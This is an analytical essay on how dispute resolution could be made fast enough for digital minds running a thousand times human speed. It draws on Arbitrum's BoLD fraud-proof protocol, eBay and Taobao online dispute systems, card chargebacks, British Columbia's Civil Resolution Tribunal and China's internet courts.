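A system of this kind already protects large sums. Arbitrum processes transactions away from Ethereum, a public blockchain, and reports the results there. Ethereum does not verify each report, but it can act as the slow referee. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes both Arbitrum's original dispute system and BoLD, the protocol its developers designed to replace it. In the original, each side had a chess clock that ran only while that side had a move to make, and a side whose clock ran out lost. A court could use such clocks to enforce deadlines set in subjective time. The developers also reduced the number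 of rounds by cutting the disputed stretch into more than two pieces at a time. With 32 pieces, 2^40 steps would need eight rounds.

In the original system, an attacker could delay the outcome by entering a dispute under several names and having its accomplices lose to one another on purpose, as slowly as the rules allowed. Each extra entry added about two challenge periods. With ten entries and a challenge period of one week, the delay could reach about twenty weeks, which a kilo-em would experience as more than 380 years. BoLD makes each side commit to the whole history of the computation, so there is only one correct move at every stage and any honest participant can make it. The time limit then applies to the dispute as a whole. If the designer ran out of money halfway through, somebody else could continue its side of the case.

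The protocol can handle disagreements over as many as 2^69 steps, according to Arbitrum. It narrows them in levels, first to a block of transactions, then to a stretch of steps within it, then to a single step. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* shows this by replaying a real sequence of moves from a test network.

### Why halving fails for "reasonable"

All of this relies on the computation being deterministic, so that only one history is correct, as Arbitrum's *BoLD* states. Many legal questions lack this property. Suppose the contract promised "reasonable support" for the client's files. The parties might agree about every word of the contract, every test result and every message, and still disagree about whether supporting four fifths of the ledgers was reasonable.

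The parties could not narrow this dispute by halving it, because no agreed rule leads from the facts to an answer. To decide what was reasonable, a judge weighs the price, the customs of the trade and what the client disclosed about its files. If the parties did narrow their dispute to a single point, it might be how much weight the low price deserves, and the referee would still have to make the kind of judgment it was trying to avoid.

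The parties could agree in advance to use a particular language model, with fixed settings, to decide what is reasonable. Running a model is a computation, so a referee could use halving to check that somebody ran it correctly. This would confirm what the model's answer was, but not whether the answer was good.

Halving is still useful for the factual part of such a case. It can establish how many ledgers the program fails on, so the judge only has to decide whether that many failures are acceptable.

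*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) extends the method beyond exact computation. A referee must decide which of two predictive models is more accurate when checking a prediction is expensive, as when the models predict how proteins interact and a check requires a laboratory experiment. The referee relies on two competing provers, at least one of them honest. In the basic version it makes only one check and almost always picks a model whose error rate is at most slightly higher than the better one's. This would help a fast court a great deal, because physical checks are what delay it. Two experts who disagreed about a thousand predictions could argue until a single inspection settled which of them had lied. But in the hardest cases the provers need an exponentially growing amount of computation. The method also requires a question with a true answer that an inspection can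 find, such as whether a pipe leaks, so it could not settle whether a plumber took reasonable care.

### How long to leave a result open

An appeal or a challenge needs a deadline. If the window is too short, errors become final before anyone objects, and if it is too long, the disputed money stays frozen and the parties can't plan.

Arbitrum leaves each reported result open to dispute for about seven days, or about 19 subjective years for a kilo-em (*k* = 1,000). A dispute that begins at the last moment can add another seven days, for a total of 38 years. Smaller systems are quicker but still too slow. *Accord* (2026), a design for paid juries on the Solana blockchain, gives the example of a client and a freelance developer disputing $2,000 in escrow. The process takes about four days, including a 72-hour window for appeals, or eleven subjective years for a kilo-em.

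Alvarez and colleagues estimate that an honest party needs only several hours of the seven days to make all its moves. The rest allows for censorship, in which an attacker keeps the honest party's messages off Ethereum. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) explains why the period is a week. An attacker with enough control over Ethereum could block messages completely, but the Ethereum community widely accepts that this could not last more than seven days before participants responded by agreeing to continue from a version of the ledger that the attacker did not control.

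Berger and colleagues also study a cheaper attack, in which the attacker bribes whoever assembles each block of transactions to leave the defender's move out. In their simplest model, the two sides bid for every block. If the window contains *T* blocks and the defender needs to get *N* moves through, the attacker can be sure of winning only if

attacker's budget ≥ defender's budget × (*T* − *N* + 1) / *N*.

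The defender spreads its money evenly over its *N* moves, while the attacker has to match it in almost every block. Ethereum adds a block about every twelve seconds. For a defender that needs 40 moves, the formula gives these results.

| Challenge window | How long it feels at *k* = 1,000 | Money the attacker needs for each $1 the defender has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 days | $6.50 |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | $179 |
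| 7 days | 19 years | $1,259 |

The defender's protection against bribery depends on the number of blocks, so a faster ledger could provide the same protection in less time. If it added a block every twelve milliseconds, ten minutes would protect the defender as well as a week does on Ethereum, and would feel like a week to a kilo-em. Kilo-ems running their own ledger might even organise a response to a complete blockade in that time. If the response depended on humans, the window would have to stay about as long as it is now.

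The cost of a frozen payment depends on how fast the economy grows. Freezing a $1,000 fee for a week costs about $1 if the money could earn 5% a year, but about $175 in the em economy, which doubles every month. Freezing it there for 43 minutes, which feels like a month at *k* = 1,000, would cost about 70 cents.

Two kilo-ems could therefore choose the short window and give up very little. But the window also has to suit other people affected by the result. Suppose the court awards the designer a piece of software that belongs to a human who was not a party to the case. The award becomes final forty-three minutes later, and the owner may have been asleep the whole time. The court could give a longer window to anyone who did not receive notice in time, but then the designer could not be sure that it owned the software. As a compromise, the court could release the money quickly and keep some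 other security in place until slower people have had time to object.

### Acting before the review is over

A court can shorten the wait without shortening the review by letting some action proceed while it is under way. The table lists five ways to do this or to check decisions that nobody has contested.

| Device | What happens to the disputed fee | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional decision | The winner gets it at once and must return it if a reviewer reverses the decision | The winner has spent it |
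| Escrow | A third party or a program holds it | The winner needs it to keep running |
| Bond | The winner gets it after depositing security | The winner can't afford the deposit |
| Random audit | The winner gets it, and a reviewer later checks a sample of cases | The auditor repeats the judge's errors |
| Restoring an earlier state | The court puts its records back as they were before the decision | Others have relied on those records |

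Whether a decision should take effect at once depends on how often decisions are wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is. With 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, immediate payment does less harm on average than waiting, unless making a wrongful payment is more than nine times as bad as delaying a rightful one. Appealed decisions are wrong more often, 64% of the time in the example, which may be a reason to stop payment whenever the loser appeals.

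That rule would undermine the sorting on which Shavell's theory depends. A client that deserved to lose would expect to gain $50 from an appeal on the merits, so a $100 fee would deter it. But if the appeal also let it keep $1,000 for another week, in an economy that doubles every month, the appeal would be worth about $225. Many more losers would appeal just to delay payment. The court can avoid this by keeping the review short, or by requiring an appellant who wants to stop the payment to post a bond that covers the cost of the delay.

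Arbitrum prices its bonds this way. One dispute delays every withdrawal from the system, so a false claim harms people who aren't involved. In October 2024 the system held about $3.4 billion. At 5% a year, an extra week's delay would have cost the owners about $3.27 million, and Arbitrum recommended a bond of more than $3.7 million for anyone who posts results. It expects its full set of bonds to make attackers spend $6.46 for every dollar that defenders spend. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would require a bond of about $2.56 billion to open a challenge. Groups of honest people can pool their money to meet the actual requirements, but a lone em that earns barely enough to pay for its hardware could not post even a modest bond without help, so bonds also discourage true claims from the poor.

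Random audits don't require an honest winner to post a deposit, but they still rely on the threat of a penalty. Suppose a party can gain $1,000 by making a false claim, and an audit will always expose it. If the penalty is $9,000, auditing slightly more than 10% of claims makes lying unprofitable on average. If the party has only $250 that the court can take, the court has to audit more than 80%.

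Audits can also find errors that the losing parties never noticed, but they are a poor way to correct those errors. In the worked example, 875 decisions go unappealed and only twenty of those are wrong. If the reviewer audited a tenth of the 875, it would correct about two errors and wrongly reverse about four correct decisions. The court would do better to use the audit to estimate its error rate, and to reverse an uncontested decision only after a second, different reviewer has agreed.

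A court that keeps backups of its records can undo an error by restoring an earlier one, which is roughly what Ethereum's participants would do in response to a long blockade. But if the court returned a ledger to its state of an hour ago to cancel one wrongful payment, it would also cancel every honest payment made since. It is usually fairer to leave the records alone and add a new entry that reverses the wrongful payment.

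Restoring a mind is far more serious. Suppose a court wrongly ordered a kilo-em altered and discovered the mistake a day later. It could load the archive from just before the order, but the em has lived 2.7 subjective years since then and may not want to lose them. Running the restored copy alongside the altered one would spare those years but leave two people with a claim to the same savings and job.

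### What a reversal can't undo

A wrong decision does more damage the more people rely on it before a reviewer reverses it. Suppose the court mistakenly awards the client ownership of the designer's program, and the client sells one licence each subjective day. Then

licences to unwind = *k* × days until reversal.

At *k* = 1,000, the client has sold 30 licences after 43 minutes, 1,000 after a day and 7,000 after a week, compared with seven after a week at human speed.

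The buyers may also build on what they bought. If the number of dealings that depend on the wrong decision doubles every hundred subjective days, it doubles every 2.4 hours of clock time in a kilo-em economy. After 43 minutes, little more than the original dealing depends on the decision. That grows to about ten dealings after a human reviewer's eight-hour working day and about a thousand after a full day. Within a week, the error has spread through the whole market. The doubling rate is invented, but at any steady rate of growth, a late reversal would disrupt far more dealings than an early one. Past a certain point, it would be unjust to take the program back from everyone who had paid for it honestly. The court would have to let them keep it and make the client, if still able to pay, compensate the designer in money.

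A court can limit the spread by marking the program as subject to review, so that buyers know the risk and pay less. It could also let the client use the program during the review but not sell it. Either rule slows honest business whenever the original decision was right, which in the example is nine times out of ten.

Money is the easiest thing to return after a successful appeal, but the disclosure of a secret is much harder to undo. If a provisional order makes the designer show its source code to a competitor, a later reversal can't make the competitor forget it without restoring the competitor's mind to an earlier state. A kilo-em that a court wrongly confines for one clock day lives through 2.7 years of confinement, and compensation doesn't give those years back. A court can't reverse the deletion of a mind that has no archive. With an archive from the last five subjective minutes before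 deletion, it could restore the mind almost as it was, but the mind's contracts might have lapsed and its friends might have moved on.

For orders like these, the court should finish the review before the order is carried out, even if the reviewer is slow. A pause can make the wait more bearable. If a clan asks a court to delete one of its members as a dangerous copy, the court could pause the copy while a human spends a week on the case. The copy would feel no delay, and the court could restart it if the human decided in its favour. By then the economy would have grown by about 17% and 19 years would have passed for the copy's colleagues, so it would have to find its place again.

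## What high-volume online dispute platforms have achieved

Software has settled enormous numbers of disputes over about $75 each, mainly on online marketplaces. A bond or a second judge is hardly worth its cost in a dispute that small. The people who built these systems gained speed more by designing them so that few cases needed a judge than by judging faster.

### How eBay's system worked

eBay is an online marketplace where strangers buy from one another. In 2002 it bought PayPal, a payment service that many of its buyers used, and in 2003 it hired the mediator Colin Rule to build a dispute system. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, recalls that the volume of cases ruled out human mediators. Even a staff of 1,000 could not have kept up. With 60 million disputes a year, each of them would have had to settle one every two minutes.

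Rule's team designed the process as a series of steps. A buyer first chose answers from a set of forms to report that an item had never arrived or was not as described, for example because it was broken, counterfeit or the wrong colour. The software turned these choices into a first message to the seller. Buyers could not write this message themselves, because the team had noticed that an angry opening usually soured the whole exchange. Sellers could write what they liked, since they already had the money and wanted to avoid a bad review. Some complaints ended before they became disputes. For example, if a buyer was worried after four days, eBay could explain that parcels from that seller's area took seven days on average.

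The next step was negotiation through eBay's messaging system. Either side could end it and escalate the case to eBay or PayPal for a decision, because a seller who had already been paid had reason to stall. Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel (2014), in *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process*, list the time limits then in force. A buyer had 30 days from the delivery date to contact the seller, and could ask eBay to step in if three business days of talks produced nothing. eBay then had 48 hours to decide whether the buyer would get back the price and the original postage. A winning buyer did not have to pursue the seller for the money, because the payment service could reverse the payment.

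Sellers could also complain about auction winners who never paid, and software handled these complaints up to the first appeal. The buyer had seven days to pay, show that they had already paid, or refuse. The buyer and seller could also agree to cancel the sale. Otherwise the seller could give the buyer a "strike", and buyers who got too many strikes too quickly lost their accounts. Buyers could appeal a strike, and the software granted every first appeal, though buyers did not know this. People reviewed only second and later appeals. Rule puts these at a few thousand a year, while Del Duca and colleagues refer to tens of thousands of human interventions.

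### What "resolved" means

The best-known figures for eBay's dispute system come from *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (2010), slides that Rule presented in Washington that November as eBay and PayPal's director of online dispute resolution. eBay had more than 60 million disputes a year. Software alone resolved 90% of them, and most cases ended amicably.

These are a company's figures, reported by the person who designed the system, and they are old. Del Duca and colleagues gave the same figure of 60 million disputes in 2014, and Rule gave it again in 2017. According to the 2014 article, eBay's sales were growing by about 13% a year, and disputes were growing with them. At that rate, 60 million disputes in 2010 would have grown to about 140 million by 2017, so the later articles were probably repeating an old estimate.

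The total is also hard to reconcile with Rule's statement that only about 1% of purchases cause a problem. At that rate, sixty million problems would imply six billion purchases. eBay sold $80 billion of goods each year, so the average purchase would have been about $13, although the average dispute was over $100. A likely explanation is that the total includes many unpaid auctions, which never became completed purchases.

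Del Duca and colleagues state that the unpaid-item process alone handled tens of millions of disputes a year. If so, in at least a third of the 60 million cases, a seller reported a missing payment and the buyer then paid, agreed to cancel or received a strike, without anyone weighing evidence. In many of the other cases, the two sides settled between themselves. The 90% is therefore the share of cases that closed without staff involvement, and it doesn't measure how often software would judge disputes correctly. Staff would still have had to handle the remaining 10%, which is six million cases a year, or about 16,000 a day.

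### Speed, outcome and later buying

Rule had to justify the system to executives in dollars, and satisfaction surveys were little help. People reported being satisfied only if they had won, and eBay could raise the scores for a while by paying more claims. Rule's 2012 paper, *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, instead looked at buyers' spending. The team took several hundred thousand accounts and divided each buyer's spending in the three months after a given month by their spending in the three months before it.

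Buyers who filed a dispute that month went on to spend 114% of their earlier amount, compared with 108% for buyers who filed none. Even buyers who lost their disputes increased their spending by more than those who had never complained, although Rule had expected winners to spend more and losers to leave. Buyers who settled amicably with the seller increased their spending the most, to 117%. The only filers who spent less than before were those whose cases took more than six weeks, fewer than 1% of the accounts. Buyers had also told eBay that they would rather lose quickly than wait a long time for a result.

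Rule concludes that buyers who file a dispute learn that help is available and so trust the site more. That may be right, but the study compared people who chose to file with people who did not. Someone who is buying more than usual has more purchases that can go wrong. If some of the filers were new customers whose spending was already climbing, they would have spent more afterwards whatever eBay did. The finding about slow cases has a similar weakness, because a case that takes six weeks was probably harder and more heated from the start. The study did not speed up some cases at random, which would have let eBay separate the effect of delay from that of difficulty. It also followed only buyers, so it can't show how losing a case quickly affected sellers.

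Even so, it is some evidence that people in small disputes care more about ending them early than about winning. If a kilo-em's patience depended on subjective time, it would reach the six-week limit after about one hour of clock time. The data can't confirm this, since every buyer was human.

### Taobao's volunteer jurors

Taobao, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, gets human decisions in about that time by letting ordinary users vote on disputes, which it has done since 2012. eBay's Indian site had tried a smaller version in 2008 for disputes over reviews. According to Sixth Tone, a former employee who designed the Taobao juries said the company created them mainly because the disputes were difficult, not because there were so many. The company thought users would reach fairer results than it could alone.

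*Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, by Kwan, Yang and Zhang, covers all 618,329 purchase disputes that Taobao's juries decided between June 2016 and February 2018. In a typical case, a buyer wanted a refund and the seller refused. Jurors had to pass an exam, have a good credit history on the site, and have been registered there for over a year. Taobao sent random batches of cases to random groups of jurors, who saw the evidence but not the parties' identities and voted without seeing one another's votes. For most of the period, the first side to get seven votes won, so a panel had between seven and thirteen members. Jurors earned experience points for each vote, whether or not they agreed with the majority, unlike the token-paid jurors of some blockchain systems.

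When a case needed seven votes, the median time to a decision was 73 minutes, while Taobao's own staff usually took three or four days. When Taobao required sixteen votes instead, the median rose to 22 hours, although Taobao also changed the number of cases it sent out at about the same time. For a kilo-em, 73 minutes would feel like seven weeks and 22 hours like two and a half years. Jurors spent little of this time judging. Under the seven-vote rule, the median time between the first and last votes was 31 minutes, and jurors came and went as they pleased during that time.

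Sellers complained that the juries favoured buyers, who made up about 80% of jurors. To test this, Kwan and colleagues compared how buyer and seller jurors voted on the same case. Seller jurors were about 4 percentage points more likely to vote for the seller. Since sellers received only about 40% of all votes, that is a relative increase of about 10%. The gap was about a third larger in ambiguous cases. Learning that their own side had been losing cases they thought it should win also widened the gap between jurors.

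The gap was much smaller among experienced jurors. It was 23 points for jurors who had never judged a case and just over one point, or 95% lower, at the median level of experience. That median is taken across votes, not jurors. The top 10% of jurors cast more than 90% of the votes, and the median vote came from someone who had judged over 10,000 cases. The median juror had judged only a few, and the same estimates imply a gap of about 14 points at that level. Part of the difference could have come from biased jurors giving up early, but the gap also narrowed as the same individuals went on judging.

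Kwan and colleagues simulated the juries to see how often the bias changed a result. Even if all the bias was on the buyers' side, it decided only about 2% of cases, because most votes came from veterans and most cases weren't close. Requiring sixteen votes reduced that share by only 4% to 17%, because the extra jurors were less experienced. As with Condorcet's juries, adding votes did little to correct a bias that many voters shared. Sending a case to experienced jurors only when the first five votes split three to two reduced the share by at least 40%.

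These results do not show how often the juries were right. The study had no correct answers to compare the votes with, so a mistake that buyers and sellers made equally would not appear in the results. Fewer than 100 of the cases were marked as appealed. Losers may have accepted the decisions, or they may have seen no point in disputing a small refund further.

### Systems that do not own a marketplace

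Card chargebacks reach similar volumes, though no single marketplace runs them. A cardholder asks the bank that issued the card to reverse a payment. If the complaint looks valid, the bank usually gives the customer a provisional credit and claims the money from the merchant's bank. The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence, such as a delivery receipt. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. In the United States, a credit-card holder has 60 days from the statement to dispute a billing error, and the bank must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. A kilo-em would experience 90 days as 246 years, but would have the provisional credit for much of that time.

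Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). In April 2026 it released tools that summarise dispute documents for bank analysts and can fill in merchants' response forms (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The tools reduce the time spent reading and writing, but an analyst can still review the file and make the decision.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is a public body, but its series of steps resembles eBay's more than an ordinary court's. It began in 2016 with condominium disputes and has since added small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, car accident injury claims and several other kinds of claim. A free online guide explains the law and suggests ways to settle. People who file a claim can negotiate online, then with a case manager's help, and finally get a court-enforceable decision from a tribunal member. The tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual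 Report* (2025) records 35,146 uses of the guide and 8,806 new claims. The tribunal takes the difference as a sign that many people solved their problems themselves, though some may have given up.

In that year the tribunal closed 6,928 cases. Of these, 54% ended in a settlement or withdrawal, 23% in a full decision, and 16% in a default or similar ruling against a party who had not responded or had broken the rules. The average case took 277 days, up from 208 the year before and 150 the year before that, and the median was 217 days. The tribunal received 8,806 cases, more than it closed, and by March 2025 it had 8,044 open, or about fourteen months' work at its existing pace.

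The tribunal blames its delays on rising demand and a shortage of staff, and its accounts support this. Its spending came to roughly 2,100 Canadian dollars for each case closed, and 83% of it went on salaries and benefits. A strike tested how much the software could do alone when unionised staff were absent for most of October 2025. The tribunal closed about 55% fewer cases than normal that month, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025). The tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) acknowledged that it was still trying to reduce delays in August 2026.

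The tribunal can resolve claims quickly when it prioritizes them. Claims about intimate images shared without consent took a median of 42 days because the tribunal put them at the front of the queue and had a case manager help with the evidence from the start. Other claimants presumably waited longer as a result.

### Why two public platforms closed

The Dutch platform Rechtwijzer guided separating couples through the choices in a divorce, such as where the children would live and how to divide the property, and helped them write an agreement. The country's Legal Aid Board and a research institute in The Hague developed it, with software from Modria, a company that Rule had co-founded after leaving eBay. It closed in 2017 because it had too few users to cover its costs. Divorce was a poor match for eBay's methods. Both spouses had to agree to take part, when they might agree on little else,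 and they would use the site once in their lives, so it could not become a habit. Many people also want a lawyer when their home and family are at stake.

The European Union's ODR platform failed even more plainly. According to ECC Netherlands' *ODR platform to shut down on 19 July 2025* (2025), it opened in 2016 in all the EU's languages, and the law required online traders to link to it. It had two to three million visitors a year. The platform forwarded each consumer's complaint to the trader with a request to accept an approved dispute body, but did not decide the complaint itself. Only 2% of complaints received a positive reply. About 200 cases a year went further, which implies only about 10,000 complaints a year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024) ended new complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed the platform that July, on the ground that so few cases did not justify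 the expense.

A trader who had already been paid gained nothing by agreeing to dispute resolution. eBay's sellers were also tempted to ignore complaints, but eBay could decide without them and refund the buyer. The table compares the systems on this point.

| System | Can it proceed if the other side refuses? | How the winner gets the money | Volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay, about 2010–2014 | Yes | The platform refunds the buyer | Over 60 million disputes a year | About 5 days if the buyer escalates at once |
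| Taobao juries | Yes | The platform freezes the payment or takes the seller's deposit | 618,329 cases, June 2016 to February 2018 | Median 73 minutes with seven votes needed |
| Card chargebacks | Yes | The banks reverse the payment | 106 million in 2025 (Visa) | Up to 90 days under US credit-card law |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | Yes | The loser pays, or the winner goes to court | 6,928 cases closed in 2024/25 | Median 217 days |
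| Rechtwijzer | No | The couple carry out their own agreement | Too few to cover its costs | Depends on the couple |
| EU platform | No | Another body must take the case | About 200 cases passed on a year | Depends on that body |

### What made speed possible

eBay could choose which disputes to handle and chose easy ones, while the Canadian tribunal has to judge whatever falls within its jurisdiction, including who caused a car accident. This difference helps explain why the tribunal is slow even though it, like eBay, has power over the other side.

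eBay kept the stakes small by limiting a buyer's claim to the price and postage. Del Duca and colleagues imagine a phone whose faulty battery sets fire to the buyer's house and burns the family. The buyer could recover the price of the phone through eBay, but would have to go to court for anything more. Small stakes also made mistakes less harmful. Granting every first appeal against a strike must have let off some buyers who deserved theirs, but a strike did so little harm that checking each one would have been a waste.

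Because buyers had only two main complaints about purchases, a few questions could sort nearly every case. eBay needed much longer rules for expensive goods. Its separate scheme for vehicles, which covered sales of up to $50,000, had to specify how many miles an odometer could be off and which parts of a car counted. The basic guarantee excluded services. Del Duca and colleagues point out that a buyer can't return a service and that its quality is often a matter of opinion.

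eBay also had most of the evidence before anyone complained, since the listing, the payment and the messages were all on its own computers. Those records helped it prevent disputes as well. Many arguments over returns were about who should pay the postage, so eBay had sellers state their terms when they listed an item. In the next quarter, disputes about returns fell by almost 30%.

Control of the money saved time because the winner did not have to collect a debt and the loser gained nothing by stalling. Winners at the Canadian tribunal may still have to go to court to get paid, and some complained in its survey that it does not enforce its own decisions.

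The designer's unpaid bill has some of these advantages. The sum is small, the records are complete, and the fee could be in escrow. But writing a program is a service, and eBay refused to hear questions like whether a program that fails on a fifth of the ledgers is good enough. The parties could have made this the kind of dispute eBay handled by agreeing beforehand on a set of test ledgers and a deduction for each ledger the program failed on. A platform could then have run the test and divided the fee without deciding what was reasonable.

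eBay's timetable would be easy to shorten for disputes like that. Three days of negotiation and two for a decision would feel like almost fourteen years to a kilo-em, but if everyone involved ran a thousand times faster, the same steps would take about seven minutes of clock time. This is an inference from the design, since people made the decisions at eBay's final stage and nobody has run such a system at that speed.

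### The platform as judge in its own cause

eBay wrote the rules, decided the cases that did not settle and enforced the results, all while collecting fees from sellers. Rule admits that users rarely saw it as impartial. It set their fees, chose which listings to promote and could suspend their accounts. In some disputes it was close to being a party itself. It charged sellers a fee as soon as an auction ended, even if the winner never paid, and sellers had to claim the fee back through a process whose hidden deadlines, they suspected, existed to make them fail. Sellers on Taobao, as we have seen, distrusted its juries for a different reason. Social media companies meet the same objection when they hear appeals against their own decisions to remove posts.

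Rule's slides give the usual defence, that eBay is a third party in disputes between buyers and sellers because it doesn't buy, sell or hold stock, and that it only wants the market to run smoothly. A marketplace that cheats its users will lose them to a rival, and the study of later spending gave executives a reason to pay for a decent process.

This answer is fair for an ordinary dispute over a parcel, where eBay's fee is tiny compared with the value of a repeat customer. But the study supports it less than it seems to, because buyers spent more after a dispute even when they lost, and spent less only when they had to wait. Those results would give a company a stronger reason to be quick than to be right. A marketplace also has an interest in pleasing whichever side would be harder to replace, regardless of who is right.

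Having outsiders decide disputes helps. When car dealers complained that buyers were threatening them with bad reviews to extract money, eBay sent the disputes to three independent organisations in rotation. It used rotation because complainants in internet domain name disputes could choose who would decide, and the most complainant-friendly provider got most of the cases. The independent review cost $130 per filing, which was worthwhile for a dealer who might lose over a thousand dollars in sales but too much for a dispute over a $75 parcel. Taobao's jurors were cheaper because they were volunteers, but Taobao still decided which cases they saw and how many votes were enough. *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market* (Lin, 2025) finds the system efficient but counts transparency among its remaining problems.

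Human users are also protected by their ability to go elsewhere. An eBay buyer could ask a card issuer for the money instead, or sue. Kilo-ems could not rely on a human court to restrain a platform in this way, because they would wait centuries for a hearing. They would need a rival forum that ran as fast as the platform and could obtain money that the platform held.

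## What China's internet courts and smart courts do

Since 2017, China has run internet courts that hear disputes about online dealings almost entirely online. News reports often describe them as courts with AI judges, which confuses them with two other developments: a national programme to digitise court work and language models that draft judgments.

The internet courts are trial courts with human judges. Hangzhou's opened in August 2017, and Beijing's and Guangzhou's followed in September 2018. They are still the only three, according to *Online Courts and the Expansion of Litigation* (Li, 2025). They hear disputes over matters such as online shopping, services and loans, copyright in online works, and domain names. *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* (Cao, 2025) reports that the Beijing court had concluded more than 245,000 cases by September 2025.

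The nationwide "smart court" programme began with digital files and has since added public websites for judgments and hearings, speech recognition for transcripts, and software that finds similar past cases. One motive was a shortage of judges, according to *China's E-Justice Revolution* (2021). Courts took 27 times as many cases in 2015 as in 1978, while the number of judges only about tripled between 1981 and 2015. In 2025 courts accepted 37.5 million trial and enforcement matters, 10.8% more than the year before, according to Zhu and Finder's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026).

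Systems that draft judgments are newer. *AI technologies integrate into Chinese people's daily lives at an accelerating pace* (Leng, 2025) describes a civil case in Hangzhou in which the judge read an analysis prepared by software, heard the parties by video and reached a verdict after 20 minutes. A language model then drafted the judgment, and the judge reviewed and signed it.

### An online shopping case

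Suppose a buyer orders a coat the seller advertised as pure wool, but it turns out to be polyester. The seller refuses a refund, so the buyer sues in the Beijing Internet Court. The court's *White Paper on the Application of Internet Technology in Judicial Practice* (2019) describes most of the steps in such a case as they stood that year.

To file the claim, the buyer registers with a face scan, and software turns the details into a formal complaint. A buyer with questions can ask the "AI virtual judge", a 3D figure the court made from images of real judges. It could answer 82 preset questions in four categories and had no part in deciding cases.

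Software also produces the summons and sends it electronically. If necessary, the court can send a pop-up notice that blocks the seller's phone until the seller presses "Confirm", and the receipt helps to prove that the seller was notified. Critics have compared the pop-up to a computer virus. In ordinary Chinese cases, serving documents could take from a few days by post to three months by public announcement.

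The two sides may then try online mediation, which succeeded in about a quarter of attempts in the court's first year. If it fails, they submit evidence. The court has data links with online marketplaces, so it can obtain records of the sale directly. The buyer may also have saved the seller's page before the seller could change it, and recorded the file's digital fingerprint on the court's blockchain, the Tianping Chain. Software checks whether the file matches the fingerprint. A match can't rule out tampering before the fingerprint was recorded, so the judge still has to decide whether the evidence is authentic, relevant and lawful.

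Recording a page on the blockchain can cost as little as one yuan, while a notary's certificate could cost as much as an entire 4,000-yuan award. By August 2019 the blockchain held 6.4 million pieces of evidence, but the court had checked evidence from it in only 218 cases, and only ten of those ended in a judgment.

A human judge hears the case by video. In Hangzhou's court, an avatar in a black robe did some of the routine talking. At a pretrial meeting, it asked whether the defendant objected to the blockchain evidence. Officials said human judges monitored the proceedings and made the major rulings, according to Courthouse News' *Chinese Digital Courts*.

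After the hearing, the judge decides whether the seller misdescribed the coat and what the buyer should get. For five common types of case, software extracts the parties' details and the facts from the file and fills in a document template, which the judge corrects and completes. The court estimated that this cut the time needed to write and check each document from at least an hour to half an hour or less. Another program tracks deadlines and refers some overdue matters to the court's leaders.

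If the seller appeals, the file reaches an ordinary court in 30 seconds, and other human judges take over. If the seller neither appeals nor pays, the court can search for the seller's assets online and ask marketplaces such as Taobao to help collect the money.

### Where the "AI judge" figures came from

Human judges made the Beijing rulings that *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?* (Mystal, 2026) attributes to AI. Mystal correctly reports that the cases take an average of 40 days, with 37-minute hearings, and that litigants accept 98% of the rulings without appeal.

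The figures of 40 days and 37 minutes come from a white paper that the Beijing Internet Court published in September 2019 about its first year. Cao (2019) reported them at the time in *Beijing Internet Court handles mountains of casework, online*. China Justice Observer's *Beijing Internet Court's First Year at a Glance* (2019) adds that litigants did not appeal in 98.3% of cases. It also lists the court's staff as 35 judges, with more than ten years' experience on average, and 105 assistants and clerks. Software generated about half the text of the court's judgments, rulings and settlements.

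Mystal also quotes a description of a "holographic judge" made from images of several judges. This closely matches the virtual judge that answered 82 questions about how to sue. People retelling the story seem to have credited this help tool with the whole court's caseload.

The 35 judges closed 25,333 cases, or 724 each, about three per working day. They could work this fast partly because nearly 78% of the cases the court accepted were about copyright, many of them alike, and the judges used a simplified procedure for 95%. The court had held only 5,942 online hearings by August 2019, so most cases must have ended without one, for example because the plaintiff withdrew or the parties settled.

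Official averages for the other internet courts are similar. The table's figures for these courts come from Zhou (2022), in *Judicial Interpretations of Provisions of the Supreme People's Court on Several Issues*, and from two Xinhua news reports, *China's online courts reduce case handling time by half* (2019) and *China's Internet courts cut trial time by 70 percent* (2020).

| Court and period | Average hearing | Average time to finish a case | Source |
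|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, first year | 28 minutes | 41 days | Zhou |
| Beijing, first year | 37 minutes | 40 days | China Justice Observer |
| All three, to October 2019 | 45 minutes | 38 days | Xinhua |
| All three, reported in October 2020 | 29 minutes | 42 days | Xinhua |

In Beijing the average hearing took less than a thousandth of the 40 days. If a machine had heard and decided the coat case instantly, the buyer would still have waited almost as long, because the rest of the time is spent on notice, replies, evidence, mediation, writing and queues. A kilo-em would experience those 40 days as 110 years.

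The Supreme People's Court, China's highest, credited online procedure with cutting the time by about half. Li compared the three cities with a weighted mix of other cities where the length of internet disputes had previously followed the same trend. By this comparison, cases finished only about 13% sooner after the internet courts opened. (Li gives 14%, but the underlying estimate, a fall of 0.135 in the logarithm of case length, equals 12.6%.) Much of the official saving may arise because disputes over a coat or a copied photo are easier to decide than the average lawsuit.

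Cheaper procedure also led to more lawsuits. Li estimates that each internet court added about 1,700 cases to its city every half-year, with a larger increase among cases where a party had a lawyer. Some of the people who sued would previously have settled or given up. A fast court for digital minds could see a similar increase, so it would need spare capacity to stay fast.

### What a low appeal rate shows

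A 98% acceptance rate is evidence that the court's decisions usually ended the dispute, but not that they were right. As Shavell's theory implies, someone who wrongly loses a claim over a cheap coat may find an appeal not worth the cost. A company that sues over hundreds of photographs may treat an occasional bad decision as a business expense. Similarly, the small number of recorded appeals from Taobao's juries doesn't show that the juries decided correctly.

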